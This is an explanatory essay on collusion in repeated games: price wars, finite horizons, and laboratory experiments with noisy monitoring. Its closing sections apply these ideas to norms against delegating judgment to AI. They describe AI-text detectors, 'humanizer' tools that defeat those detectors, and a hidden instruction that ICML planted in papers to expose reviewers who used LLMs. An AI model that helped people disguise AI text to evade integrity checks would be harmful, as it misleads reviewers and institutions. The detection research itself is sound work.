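### Price wars during booms

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) models a cartel facing demand that varies randomly. Every firm learns the current level of demand before setting its price, and afterwards sees what the others charged. The firm with the lowest price can serve the whole market. If any firm undercuts the agreed price, all of them sell at cost from then on.

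Suppose each of N identical firms earns π in a period by keeping to the agreed price. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost Nπ. The agreement therefore holds if

(N − 1)π ≤ K,

where K is the present value of the profits that the firm would lose in future. Demand in one period reveals nothing about demand in the next, so K is the same in a boom as in a slump. But profit at the monopoly price rises with demand. When demand is high enough to break the condition, the cartel has to lower its price until π is no more than K/(N − 1).

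Suppose two ice-cream sellers on a beach have costs of $1 per ice cream, and each customer will pay up to $3. Cool weeks bring 100 customers and hot weeks 300, and the two are equally likely. At $3, each seller earns $100 in a cool week and $300 in a hot one, and could double this by undercutting the other. If the discount factor δ is 0.55, each seller's future profits are worth at most $244, which is enough to deter undercutting in cool weeks but not in hot ones. The best they can do is to charge $3 in cool weeks and about $2.05 in hot ones. Each then earns $157 in a hot week and could gain another $157 by undercutting, which equals the value of the future profits that seller would lose.

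If hot weeks brought 400 customers, each seller could still earn only $157, so the price would have to fall to $1.79. The agreement also depends on the sellers being able to choose a price between $1 and $3. If they could charge only $1 or $3, they would compete in every hot week, and their future profits would be worth only $61. That is less than the $100 a seller could gain by undercutting in a cool week, so the whole agreement would fail.

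In this model, collusion is harder with more firms even though monitoring is perfect, because a price-cutter can take customers from all its rivals. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) shows that when demand is steady, N firms need a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/N to sustain collusion. This minimum rises from 0.5 with two firms to 0.67 with three.

Green and Porter's price wars are punishments that follow weak demand the firms cannot observe. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms lower prices when everyone can see that demand is strong, to reduce the temptation to cheat rather than to punish a rival. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, found a similar effect when each firm's costs vary and only that firm knows them. If the firms are impatient, the best symmetric agreement may let a firm with temporarily low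 costs cut its price without retaliation when demand is high.

Rotemberg and Saloner's result is weaker when firms choose quantities instead of prices. With linear demand and costs, a boom still increases the temptation to cheat, but the cartel's price can rise as long as it rises less than a monopolist's would. With some other demand curves, a boom can even reduce the temptation.

Their evidence is suggestive but thin. From 1947 to 1981, the price of American cement relative to other prices tended to fall by 0.4% to 0.9% for each additional percentage point of growth in national output. They acknowledge that these estimates leave out other influences, such as changes in capacity. They cite a study by Timothy Bresnahan, which found that American carmakers' prices looked competitive in the boom year of 1955 but collusive in 1954 and 1956. They also attribute the railway cartel's price wars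 to high demand, though Ellison's later tests favoured Green and Porter's explanation.

### When firms expect demand to fall

Firms often have some idea of whether demand is about to rise or fall. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) allows for this. In their model, the gain from cheating is greatest during booms, but collusion is hardest during recessions, because firms have less future profit to lose. At the same level of demand, the price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

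Suppose the ice-cream sellers' customers follow a predictable six-week cycle. The sellers' discount factor is now 0.62, high enough for them to charge $3 every week if hot and cool weeks came at random.

| Week | Customers | Gain from undercutting a price of $3 | Value of future profits | Highest price they can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $100 | $370 | $3.00 |
| 2 | 200 | $200 | $397 | $3.00 |
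| 3 | 300 | $300 | $340 | $3.00 |
| 4 | 300 | $300 | $274 | $2.83 |
| 5 | 200 | $200 | $243 | $3.00 |
| 6 | 100 | $100 | $291 | $3.00 |

Weeks 3 and 4 are equally busy, but the sellers can charge $3 only in week 3, because another busy week follows. Future profits are lowest in week 5, but by then the gain from undercutting has also fallen. As Ivaldi and colleagues explain, collusion is hardest at the start of a recession, when demand is still high but declining.

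Later work found exceptions. According to *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, firms with little enough capacity may find collusion harder when demand is rising, because they could still earn good profits during a price war and so would have less to lose by cheating. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* finds that the best collusive price may rise in booms if fast growth tends to continue, and fall if it tends to reverse.

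### A collapse that everyone foresees

If future profits are certain to disappear, the threat of losing them may not deter undercutting even today. Suppose the two bakers know that a supermarket will open in 52 weeks and that they will then have to sell at cost, whatever they have done before. Week 52 is then like the known last round of a finite game. Both bakers undercut that week because doing so has no later consequences. Restraint in week 51 therefore can't be rewarded in week 52, so they undercut then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to today.

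The argument requires only that what happens after the collapse does not depend on what the bakers did before it. It holds however patient they are and however good their monitoring is, even if they don't part ways in week 52.

Restraint can unravel in this way even if the game has no last round. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which the discount factor starts close to 1 and gradually falls towards one half. On the bakers' scale, players can sustain restraint if g is 1, because the required discount factor is exactly one half. If g is 1.5, they need a discount factor of 0.6. Theirs will eventually fall below that, and because they know this from the start, they defect in every round.

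A growing gain from defecting can have the same effect. Suppose g starts at 0.5 and grows by 10% a year, as it might if defecting meant relying on an AI system that kept improving. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the largest gain that the threat of permanent defection can deter is 19, and g passes this after about 38 years. If everyone knows that only mutual defection will be sustainable after that, restraint fails immediately, while g is still 0.5.

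Players who can cooperate by degrees may do better. Benoît and Krishna discuss work by Bernheim and Dasgupta on games in which the chance of another round falls towards zero. Restraint unravels in these games if players have a fixed list of actions and the one-shot game has a single equilibrium. But some cooperation can survive if players can make very small concessions and the chance of another round falls slowly enough, because a small concession creates only a small temptation to cheat.

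### An uncertain end

The bakers' agreement can survive if they never know which week will be the last. Suppose there is a 30% chance each week that the supermarket will open before the next. A baker with a discount factor of 0.95 then has an effective discount factor of

0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665.

Under perfect monitoring, the largest gain the bakers can deter is δ/(1 − δ), which falls from 19 to about 2. The table also shows the detection rate they would need if they relied on a noisy public signal with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

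| Chance per week that the agreement ends | Effective δ | Largest deterrable g under perfect monitoring | Detection rate needed for g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 19 | 18% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 9.3 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.86 | 5.9 | 23% |
| 30% | 0.67 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.9 | 70% |

News that the agreement is likely to end soon can therefore undermine it immediately, even if neither the temptation nor the monitoring has changed. Ivaldi and colleagues make the same adjustment for firms that an innovative newcomer could drive out of the market. A market that shrinks by 30% every period has the same effect, since each period's profits are worth 30% less than the last.

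Uncertainty about when the supermarket will open does not sustain cooperation if the players know the latest possible date. If it is certain to open by week 52, the bakers will undercut each other in week 52 if they get that far, so they have no reason to hold back in week 51, and so on back to today. However, the date may not be common knowledge, which would require that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

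### Threats that survive the collapse

Restraint can also last until a known final date if players have more than one equilibrium available afterwards. Suppose the bakers can share a delivery van once the supermarket has opened. Sharing is worth 0.8 to each, valued in week 52, but only if both share. Each will share if they expect the other to, and not otherwise. They can therefore agree to share only if nobody has undercut the bread price. A baker who undercuts in week 52 then gains 0.5 but loses 0.8, so both keep the price up in that week and in every week before it.

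In *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985), Benoît and Krishna proved a folk theorem based on this idea. Their 1996 paper explains that the theorem applies if each player prefers some equilibrium of the one-shot game to another. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so players need something to lose outside the game.

They can create this themselves with a deposit. In one of Benoît and Krishna's examples, both players pay into a fund at the start. At the end, each proposes a way to divide it, and the fund pays out only if the proposals match. Splitting it equally is one equilibrium, and giving all of it to a player the other cheated is another. A final share of slightly more than 0.5 each would be enough to deter the bakers from undercutting in the last week.

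### Doubts about the other player's motives

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about one player's motives can sustain cooperation for most of a long game. They wanted to explain why people in experiments often cooperate for a while even when they know which round is last.

Suppose the first baker thinks there is a 10% chance that the second always plays tit-for-tat, which means starting with restraint and then copying the other's previous move. With n weeks left, the first baker can keep his price up until the second undercuts him. He earns n if the second plays tit-for-tat and loses at most 0.5 otherwise, so the expected value of this strategy is at least 0.1n − 0.5.

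If the second baker is selfish, he can earn almost as much by imitating tit-for-tat. If he undercuts first, he reveals that he is selfish. He earns at most 1.5 that week and nothing afterwards, because both bakers will undercut until the end. When enough weeks remain, he does better by continuing to imitate tit-for-tat.

If θ is the probability that the first baker gives to tit-for-tat, and future payoffs are not discounted, a selfish second baker certainly imitates it as long as more than

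(2 + 2g + 4ℓ + 2θ)/θ

weeks remain. For the bakers, this is 52 weeks if θ is 10% and 502 weeks if θ is 1%. The number does not depend on the total length of the game. In a game of 10,000 weeks, they could therefore keep the price up for all but a small part of it, and Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds overstate how early the defections begin.

Not every doubt has this effect. Suppose the first baker thinks the second might enjoy mutual restraint enough that undercutting would not tempt him. If only one of them has this kind of doubt, both still undercut from the start. If each has it about the other, they can keep the price up until near the end, but they may also fail to cooperate at all.

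Cooperation can continue even if the first baker knows that the second is selfish and only imitating tit-for-tat. As long as the second is unsure whether the first knows, he will keep up the imitation, and the first will pretend to believe him.

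## Laboratory experiments with noisy monitoring

Kreps and his co-authors set out to explain experiments in which players could see each other's every move. Later experimenters added noise. In a laboratory they can set the error rate, the temptation to defect and the chance of another round, which researchers studying real cartels have to estimate. In the usual design, students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on computers with an anonymous partner. When a random draw ends the game, everyone starts another with a new partner, so subjects can learn from experience.

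### A public signal with more and more noise

*Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) imitated Green and Porter's market with 240 students at Ohio State University. Each student chose between low output (the agreed restraint) and high output. On the bakers' scale, g was 0.33 and ℓ was 0.11, and the chance of another round was 0.9. Partners did not see each other's choices, but both saw the same number, which averaged 20 if both held back, 18 if one defected and 16 if both did. The computer added a random amount to this number, and its average size, β, differed between groups of students.

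With the noise they used, for any trigger of 18 or less, a number below the trigger is e^(2/β) times as likely after one defection as after none. This likelihood ratio is the L in the earlier formula, 1 − g/(L − 1), which gives the best payoff that partners can reach in an equilibrium that treats them alike. The table compares this payoff with what the students earned after the first two games. In one control treatment, students saw no signal, and in the other they saw their partner's move exactly but changed partners every round.

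| Treatment | Likelihood ratio L | Best payoff in theory | Average payoff of the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | no upper limit | 1 | 0.85 |
| β = 1 | 7.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| β = 4 | 1.65 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| β = 10 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| No noise, new partner every round | not applicable | 0 | 0.42 |

Payoffs fell as noise rose, but less steeply than the theory predicts. Students earned less than they could have when the signal was good and more than predicted when it was poor. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that random mistakes could explain both results. A mistaken defection triggers unnecessary punishment when the signal is good, while mistaken cooperation raises payoffs when the signal is poor and players should be defecting.

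The surplus at β = 10 seems to be mostly initial goodwill that had not yet faded. It was not significantly larger than the surplus among students who changed partners every round, and payoffs in both treatments declined with experience. The result at β = 4 is harder to explain this way, because payoffs there were already above the theoretical limit and still rose with experience. By the last game, 85% of students started with restraint in the three treatments where restraint can be an equilibrium, compared with 41% in the others.

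Most of the behaviour fitted a simple rule of cooperating if the latest number was above some level and defecting otherwise. Students did not punish forever, and a rule that always ended punishment after one round fitted poorly. At β = 4 the simple rule failed too, because students who had just defected seemed to want a higher number before cooperating.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz's argument about quick reactions has also been tested in the laboratory. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had subjects choose output in a market with a noisy price, and varied how long they had to wait before changing their output. With the noisy price, quick reactions no longer helped subjects collude.

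### Defections by accident

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, added noise to the moves themselves. Their 384 subjects played at a Harvard laboratory, where a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players knew when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move, so they couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate defection. The chance of another round was 7/8. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, which corresponds to a g of 2, 1, 0.67 or 0.33.

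At g = 2, partners who never made errors could sustain cooperation with a discount factor as low as 0.67, well below the 0.875 used in the experiment. With the errors, permanent punishment after any defection would sustain cooperation only if the discount factor were at least 0.91, and Fudenberg and colleagues report that constant defection is the only equilibrium. Subjects cooperated 32% of the time in this version and 49% to 61% of the time in the other three, which all have cooperative equilibria.

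At g = 0.33, the experimenters also tried lower error rates. Cooperation was 78% with no errors and 82% when one move in 16 went wrong, so a little noise did not visibly reduce cooperation. It was 59% when one move in eight went wrong.

Subjects coped with the errors by being slow to punish. In the versions with cooperative equilibria, they cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds that followed a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Subjects who faced errors were also somewhat more willing to resume cooperation once it had broken down, doing so in 18% to 33% of rounds, compared with 6% to 28% without errors.

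Leniency helps players sustain cooperation when some defections are accidental. If both partners always mean to cooperate, at least one of them defects by accident in 23% of rounds. Grim would then end their cooperation after about four rounds, half the length of an average game. A player who punishes only after two defections in a row is much less likely to punish an accident. A partner who always means to cooperate defects in both of two given rounds only 1.6% of the time, while one who always means to defect does so in both 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio between intending to defect and intending to cooperate is therefore 49 for a pair of defections, compared with 7 for a single one.

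This rule, called tit-for-two-tats, was among the most common cooperative strategies, along with a version that punishes for two rounds and versions of Grim that wait for two or three bad rounds. These strategies can be exploited, because a partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting will rarely provoke someone who waits for two defections in a row. Few subjects used ordinary tit-for-tat.

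Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones wherever a cooperative equilibrium existed. Yet in every version many subjects seemed to always defect, and no strategy accounted for more than 30% of subjects. Fudenberg and colleagues take this variety as evidence that people were still learning what worked. They also had subjects divide money with a stranger after the games, and concluded that generosity was not a key factor in who cooperated when cooperation paid well. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists one repetition of the experiment, which succeeded.

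### Private signals

Cooperation should be hardest to sustain under private monitoring, since the equilibria that support it depend on delicate randomization. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested this by varying only the monitoring. Their 206 subjects at New York University played with g and ℓ both at 0.36 and a 0.9 chance of another round. Under perfect monitoring, subjects saw their partner's move. In the other two treatments, the computer reported each move wrongly 10% of the time. Both partners saw both reports under public monitoring, while under private monitoring each saw only the report about the other. The first three rows of the table cover the last four games of each session.

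| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the opening round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Rounds in which both partners chose the same action | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of subjects who always defect | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Estimated share with lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

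Subjects with private signals cooperated as often as those with perfect monitoring. They matched their partner's action slightly less often, but still much more often than by chance. Cooperation was highest under public monitoring. The difference from perfect monitoring was statistically significant when all rounds were pooled, but not in the first round.

Subjects had more reason than the farmer to believe a bad signal, because they could not be sure that their partner had cooperated. If 61% of partners cooperate in the opening round and 10% of reports are wrong, a bad signal is correct 85% of the time. Aoyagi and colleagues note, in connection with the randomized equilibria of private monitoring, that when people meet a new partner for each game, a population in which some use Grim and others always defect has the same effect as one partner who chooses between the two at random. The variety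 among subjects may therefore supply the doubt that Sekiguchi's players had to create by randomizing. It does not reproduce his equilibrium exactly, because at a discount factor of 0.9 his players would also have to split the repeated game into several separate games.

Subjects with private signals still cooperated, but only 46% of the time. When g equals ℓ, a pair's average payoff equals its rate of cooperation, so these subjects earned 0.46. The best belief-free rule would have earned them 0.96.

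The strategies also differed from those in the theory. Under perfect monitoring, the most common were always defect, tit-for-tat and Grim. With private signals, about 20% of subjects seemed to keep a running score. They started at zero, added a point for each good signal and subtracted one for each bad signal, kept the score between minus two and plus two, and cooperated unless it was negative. About another 10% used a version of Grim triggered by three bad signals in a row. In the published version (2019), Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the effect of noise on players' earnings.

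Belief-free equilibria make a sharper prediction that subjects did not follow. In the simplest of them, which uses only the latest signal, a player's chance of cooperating has to be higher after a good signal than after a bad one by

g/[δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + g)],

where ε is the error rate. With the numbers in this experiment, the gap should be 29 percentage points under perfect monitoring and 37 with either kind of noise. Averaged over individual subjects, the actual gaps were 35 points under perfect monitoring, 25 under public and 30 under private. Subjects responded less to noisy signals, not more.

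According to Aoyagi and colleagues, Matsushima and Toyama had found the same thing in 2013. They compared private signals that were correct 90% of the time with signals that were correct 60% of the time. Subjects cooperated more when the signals were more accurate, and also reacted to them more strongly. Matsushima and Toyama suggested that people feel psychological costs when they cooperate or defect, which would make them reciprocate even without a strategic reason. People who treat a signal as evidence would naturally react less to it if it is often wrong. But this means that worse monitoring weakens deterrence in two ways, because defections are harder to see and people respond less to what they do see.

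The experiments give conflicting results on whether a little noise reduces cooperation. Noise reduced cooperation in the experiment with a single noisy number, but not in the Harvard experiment when one move in 16 went wrong, and public monitoring with 10% errors produced more cooperation than perfect monitoring. One difference is that the single number could not show which partner had defected, whereas the other experiments provided a separate signal about each partner. This distinction is very important in theory, but none of these studies isolates its effect.

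### Changing partners

Cooperation was much more fragile when subjects changed partners within a game. John Duffy and Jack Ochs (2009) compared fixed pairs with groups of 6 and 14 whose members were randomly paired each round. Each subject saw exactly what the current partner did but learned nothing about the other pairs. The subjects were patient enough for contagion to be an equilibrium. Aoyagi and Fréchette report that cooperation emerged in the fixed pairs but dropped to almost 0% by the end with random matching.

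Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari ran similar experiments from 2009 onwards. Aoyagi and colleagues interpret them as confirming that cooperation among randomly matched strangers is fragile and possible only in very small groups. In one of these experiments, with groups of four, total cooperation declined much as it would if everyone followed Grim. But individual behavior varied far more than this pattern suggests, and few subjects followed Grim.

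People who always defect may be part of the reason. In the experiment that compared three kinds of monitoring, estimates of their share ranged from 19% to 31%. If a fifth of subjects always defect, only 26% of groups of six and 4% of groups of 14 contain none of them. As Ellison warned, one such player is enough to stop contagion from enforcing cooperation. A fixed pair has a 64% chance of containing none, and a defector in one pair does not affect the other pairs.

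Cooperation among strangers also depends on the payoffs. The Ohio State students who changed partners every round earned an average of 0.42, with a g of only 0.33. Aoyagi and Fréchette attribute this to payoffs they had chosen to encourage cooperation.

### Groups of up to nine

Larger groups may cooperate less because restraint is no longer an equilibrium, or because members don't trust enough of the others to try it. Most earlier experiments could not separate these explanations because adding players also changed the incentive to defect. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) kept that incentive fixed by making a player's payoff depend on the proportion of the others who cooperate, so g and ℓ are the same in a group of nine as in a pair.

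The 142 subjects, at the University of Düsseldorf, played in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. Each game ran in continuous time and lasted a minute on average. Subjects could change their action at any moment and always knew how many others were cooperating, though not which ones. Monitoring was therefore almost instant and free of noise, and players were far more patient than the Grim strategy requires.

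Cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. In groups of four or more, cooperation almost disappeared within the first minute. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate, with cooperation rising by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven. Larger groups showed no such improvement.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann explain the decline by extending the calculation for a player who is unsure whether the opponent follows Grim or always defects. If each opponent is equally likely to do either, trying to cooperate is worthwhile only when

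δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/[g + ℓ + (1/2)^(N − 2)].

For N = 2 this is the stricter threshold from the two-player experiments. The table gives results for g = ℓ = 1. Its last column shows how likely each opponent must be to follow Grim, given the actual discount factor of 0.998 per tenth of a second.

| Players | Lowest δ if everyone is sure to follow Grim | Lowest δ at even odds for each opponent | Trust needed in each opponent |
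|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 28% |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.996 | 45% |

Under Grim, one defector is enough to end everyone's cooperation, so the required trust rises with N because all the others have to cooperate at once. People cannot react in a tenth of a second, so the trust actually required was probably higher. If they take a full second, it rises to 60% in groups of nine.

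This experiment suggests, in answer to Wolitzky's open question, that settling on an equilibrium gets harder in larger groups, at least when members cannot talk. Marta Boczoń and her co-authors (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion with groups of two, four and ten. Each subject benefited from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperated. According to Martínez-Martínez and Normann, Boczoń's team also let some groups communicate, which improved coordination and showed that a group can overcome this kind of uncertainty.

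Greater temptation also lowered cooperation, by about 12 percentage points when g rose from 1 to 2 and by about nine when ℓ rose from 1 to 2, averaged over group sizes. Cooperation was much lower when subjects had a slider that let them cooperate by degrees. Too few were willing to raise their own contribution and wait for the rest to follow, although in theory small concessions can build trust because little is at stake in each.

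Larger groups do not always cooperate less. Diederich and co-authors (2016) found that group size had a positive effect on cooperation in a public-goods experiment with 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100. However, most public-goods experiments have a known last round and usually change the total benefit of contributing as the group grows, so they do not test the same question as the theory of repeated games.

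### How the results compare with the theory

The table sets the main results against what equilibrium theory allows.

| Setting | Prediction | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public signal, little noise (Aoyagi and Fréchette) | Payoff of up to 0.95 | 0.77 | Falls with noise, as predicted |
| Public signal, β = 4 (same study) | Payoff of up to 0.49 | 0.70 | Survives beyond the prediction |
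| Accidental defections, g from 2 down to 1 (Fudenberg and colleagues) | A cooperative equilibrium only at g = 1 | Cooperation rises from 32% to about half | Changes as predicted, but never reaches zero |
| Private signals, 10% errors (Aoyagi and colleagues) | Only with finely tuned randomization | 46% cooperation, the same as with perfect monitoring | Survives without the predicted strategies |
| Random partners (Duffy and Ochs) | Possible through contagion | Almost no cooperation by the end | Fails although an equilibrium exists |
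| Nine players, exact count (Martínez-Martínez and Normann) | As possible as in pairs | 13% cooperation, compared with 57% in pairs | Mostly fails although an equilibrium exists |

The theory predicts the direction of change better than the level. Cooperation usually falls when noise or temptation makes it harder to sustain in equilibrium, but pairs still cooperate to some extent even where no equilibrium supports cooperation. Cooperation fails when a player has to rely on many others, whether to pass on a punishment or to start out cooperating. Equilibrium theory assumes that players expect each other to play their part, but subjects apparently did not expect this.

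### Students, small stakes and announced noise

In the private-monitoring experiment, a subject who defected typically gained eight points, or about six cents. Subjects earned $33 on average for a session of about 100 minutes. At Harvard, they took an average of 1.3 seconds to make each decision. People may be more careful and less lenient when they lose a contract because a rival defects.

Games with noise averaged only eight to ten rounds, which is long enough for subjects to use tit-for-two-tats but too short for a flour mill in Stigler's market to notice a price cut. It is also too short to test the rare, severe punishments recommended in theory for very noisy signals. Most subjects came from universities, and none of these experiments compares them with managers or officials who deal with the same rivals for years.

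Subjects also knew much more about the noise than firms usually do. The experimenters announced the error rates in advance and, after each private-monitoring game, showed both partners the full record of moves and signals, so subjects could learn how often a bad signal had been false. This may matter a great deal, because students in Feinberg and Snyder's small experiment colluded far more often if they found out afterwards which signals of cheating had been false.

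In the experiments where cooperation persisted although theory predicted it would collapse, the temptation to defect was small, with g at about a third. Cooperation was much lower at g = 2 in the Harvard experiments, and none of the experiments used values as high as 9. All the experiments with noisy signals used pairs. In the experiments with larger groups, subjects saw their current partner's move or the number of cooperators without error, so none of these studies tests the theorems on large groups with scarce information.

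## How visible and how profitable AI delegation is

AI delegation means letting an AI system make a decision, or do the judging part of a task, that a norm reserves for a person. Such a norm may still allow AI to help with everything else. For a norm of this kind, researchers have to measure how well defection is detected in real workplaces, how much a defector gains and how many players there are. Most of their measurements date from 2025 and 2026.

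### Two norms and an argument for them

Peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before a conference accepts them, is one example. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two rules for its 2026 reviewers. Some agreed not to use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, while others could use one to understand a paper and polish their reviews.

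Code review is another example. At many software firms, a colleague reads each proposed change to the code, called a pull request, before it goes into the product. A firm could let AI write the code but require a person to judge whether it is good enough. An engineer who approved changes unread because an AI reviewer had passed them would then be defecting. In both cases, delegating saves one person hours of work, while others suffer most of the harm from a poor judgment.

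*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader reason to want such norms. It argues that governments and markets serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to represent them. That reason would weaken if AI systems did the work and taxes came from AI profits. People could lose influence gradually, without any AI system seizing power. Losses in one area would also spread to others, for instance if firms used their AI profits to lobby for further automation.

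Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to give up strict human oversight, because firms that keep it would fall behind. Each firm would then gain by delegating to AI, even if people as a whole lost. This forecast depends on AI competing with people in almost every kind of work. It also concerns the combined effect of many decisions, so it gives little reason to protect any single code review.

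### Telling AI text from human text

Most evidence on detection concerns finished text, and people with little experience of LLMs are poor at telling whether AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants correctly identified the authorship of self-descriptions only 50% to 52% of the time.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to judge whether each of 60 articles was written by a human or by AI. Half were written by AI. The four people who rarely or never wrote with LLMs did little better than chance, but the five who often did were usually right. In a study summarised by *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers did slightly better than the inexperienced readers.

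Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of commercial detectors on 495 human passages written before 2022 and 594 passages by recent models, half of which imitated a particular author's style. The table gives the likelihood ratio L implied by each result.

| Judge or detector | Detection rate q | False-alarm rate p | Likelihood ratio L |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rarely write with LLMs | 56.7% | 51.7% | 1.1 |
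| University lecturers | 57% | 36% | 1.6 |
| People who often write with LLMs | 92.7% | 4.0% | 23 |
| Originality.ai, plain AI text | 99.7% | 3.8% | 26 |
| Originality.ai, AI text imitating an author | 82% | 3.8% | 21 |
| Pangram, AI text imitating an author | 90% | 0 of 495 | probably at least 150 |

Pangram made no errors in 495 passages, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, so the data give only a lower limit for L. A third detector, GPTZero, did about as well.

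These measurements are solid, but they apply only to the judges and detectors tested. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy. BFI's research brief on the study (2025, same title) reports that open-source detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for AI text. Experienced readers also vary in accuracy. In Russell's study, a majority vote of the five experts was wrong about only one of 300 articles over all five rounds, but in the last round one of the five caught none of the 30 articles that a newer model had written and disguised.

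### Edited and disguised text

A norm that lets people polish their writing with AI is much harder to enforce than a complete ban. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of scholarly articles. They had an LLM rewrite each abstract to improve its prose and write a new one from the article. Then they ran the texts through a "humanizer", a tool that disguises AI writing.

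The next table uses their results for 306 articles from 2013 to 2015, before LLMs were in common use. It compares what the detectors would flag under different norms.

| Norm and type of defection | Compliant texts flagged (Pangram / GPTZero) | Defectors' texts flagged (Pangram / GPTZero) | Likelihood ratio L (Pangram / GPTZero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI writing; defector has AI write the abstract | 0% / 0% | 97% / 84% | at least 100 / at least 87 |
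| AI may polish; defector has AI write the abstract | 64% / 38% | 97% / 84% | 1.5 / 2.2 |
| AI may polish; defector also disguises the text | 64% / 38% | 1.5% / 4% | 0.02 / 0.1 |

In the last row, L is below 1, so a flag is evidence of honesty. Punishing authors for flagged texts would encourage them to defect and disguise it.

The polishing instruction was fairly broad, since it asked the LLM to make the prose sound more human. Lighter editing may be easier to distinguish from AI-generated text. The organisers of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, had an LLM proofread and lightly copy-edit ten human-written passages, and Pangram flagged none of them, though ten passages are too few to establish a low error rate.

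Human editing can also affect detector scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editing, and some detectors scored the edited versions higher while others scored them lower. How reliable a flag is also depends on the threshold for raising it. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT were rare, but they became about ten times as common when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones.

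### Traps and version histories

To catch reviewers who used LLMs, ICML's organisers put an instruction in each paper, invisible to human readers, instead of relying on a text detector. The instruction told an LLM to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM.

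They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, so L must be extremely high. The detection rate is unknown. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but the trap works only if a reviewer gives the LLM the file and copies its answer. Agarwal and colleagues say the trap was easy to circumvent and may have caught only the most careless violations, so the true number of violators is probably higher. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. This punishment was targeted, but it also hurt the reviewers' co-authors.

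NeurIPS relied mainly on the AI-text detector Pangram to screen its 2026 position papers, which had to be "substantially written by human authors". According to NeurIPS (2026), it rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) and requested version histories for another 123. Their authors had to identify a draft from before they used AI, one from just after, and the final text, and show that the AI had not added new substance. A version history provides evidence about where the ideas came from, which a finished text cannot. But an author could still get ideas from a chatbot and type them into the first draft.

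### Use of AI and decisions by AI

Text detectors can miss a review whose judgment was delegated to an LLM and flag one whose judgment was human. If a reviewer asks an LLM whether to accept a paper, adopts its verdict and writes the review unaided, a detector will find nothing. It may, however, flag a review by someone who reached a verdict alone and had an LLM improve the English. Karr and colleagues stress that their scores concern wording, not who contributed the ideas, and ICML's trap shows only that a reviewer used an LLM at some point.

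Logs of AI tools are a better record of use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose logs recorded how much AI-written code each developer accepted every month. But an employer's logs don't cover private accounts, and TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that some employees use personal devices to conceal their AI use. Logs also don't show how carefully a developer considered the code before accepting it.

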